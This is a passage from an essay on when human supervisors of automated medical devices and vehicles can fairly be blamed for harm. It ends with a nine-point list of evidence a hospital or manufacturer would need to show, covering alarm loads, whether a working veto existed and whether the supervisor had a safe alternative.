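It is less clear how well this works. In the drone experiment, the people who felt least responsible made the best decisions, but the design gave them hardly any chance to make bad ones, so the result is weak evidence about motivation. Fear of blame can also make people protect themselves in ways that harm patients. Baird points out that if radiologists are afraid to disagree with AI, patients get unnecessary scans and tests. A nurse whose hospital punishes every missed fault may stop the device at every alarm, which in the earlier intensive-care example did more harm than ignoring all the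 alarms.

The better argument for individual accountability concerns the people who are hurt. A family told only that "the system failed" may feel that nobody has answered them. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. A nurse can describe what she saw and explain why she acted as she did. Lawton and colleagues say that clinicians also often learn from accidents and change their practice, but doubt that this will happen if nobody can explain what the software did.

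A hospital can ask the nurse, the manager who wrote the rota and the engineer who chose the alarm settings for an explanation, whether or not they were at fault. It should require much more evidence before blaming the nurse for the harm.

### What to show before blaming a supervisor

The manufacturer and the hospital usually hold that evidence, since they have the logs, test results and staffing records. They also decided what the supervisor would see and how much time she would have, so it is fair to put the burden of proof on whichever of them wants to blame her. Some careless supervisors will escape blame because a record is missing, but this rule gives manufacturers and hospitals a good reason to keep proper records.

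Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions for effective oversight into practical questions, such as whether the relevant information was available and whether the supervisor could notice and interpret it. These questions and the other evidence on vetoes suggest what a manufacturer or hospital should have to show. Uber could probably have shown most of it about Vasquez, but not the last item.

1. The supervisor had agreed to do the specific task that she is accused of neglecting, and knew that it was hers. An instruction to "monitor continuously" isn't enough.
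2. Something she could see, hear or feel indicated the fault while there was still time to act. If the only evidence was a reading from the faulty sensor, she had no warning.
3. The warning stood out from the false ones. The hospital should say how many alarms she had heard that day and how many of them had mattered.
4. People with her training notice this kind of fault and stop the device in time when they aren't expecting it. The tests should include ordinary working conditions and report the slowest responses as well as the average.
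5. The veto was working on the day, and the device would have registered it.
6. She had a safe alternative to the automatic treatment, such as a backup pump, glucose tablets or a colleague who could help.
7. She was awake, able to think clearly and free to respond. Neither the illness nor the device had impaired her judgment, and nobody had given her another patient who needed her at the same moment.
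8. Stopping the device would probably have prevented the injury or made it less serious.
9. The manufacturer and the hospital had dealt with the problems they already knew about. If they hadn't, they should admit their own share of the blame before they discuss hers.
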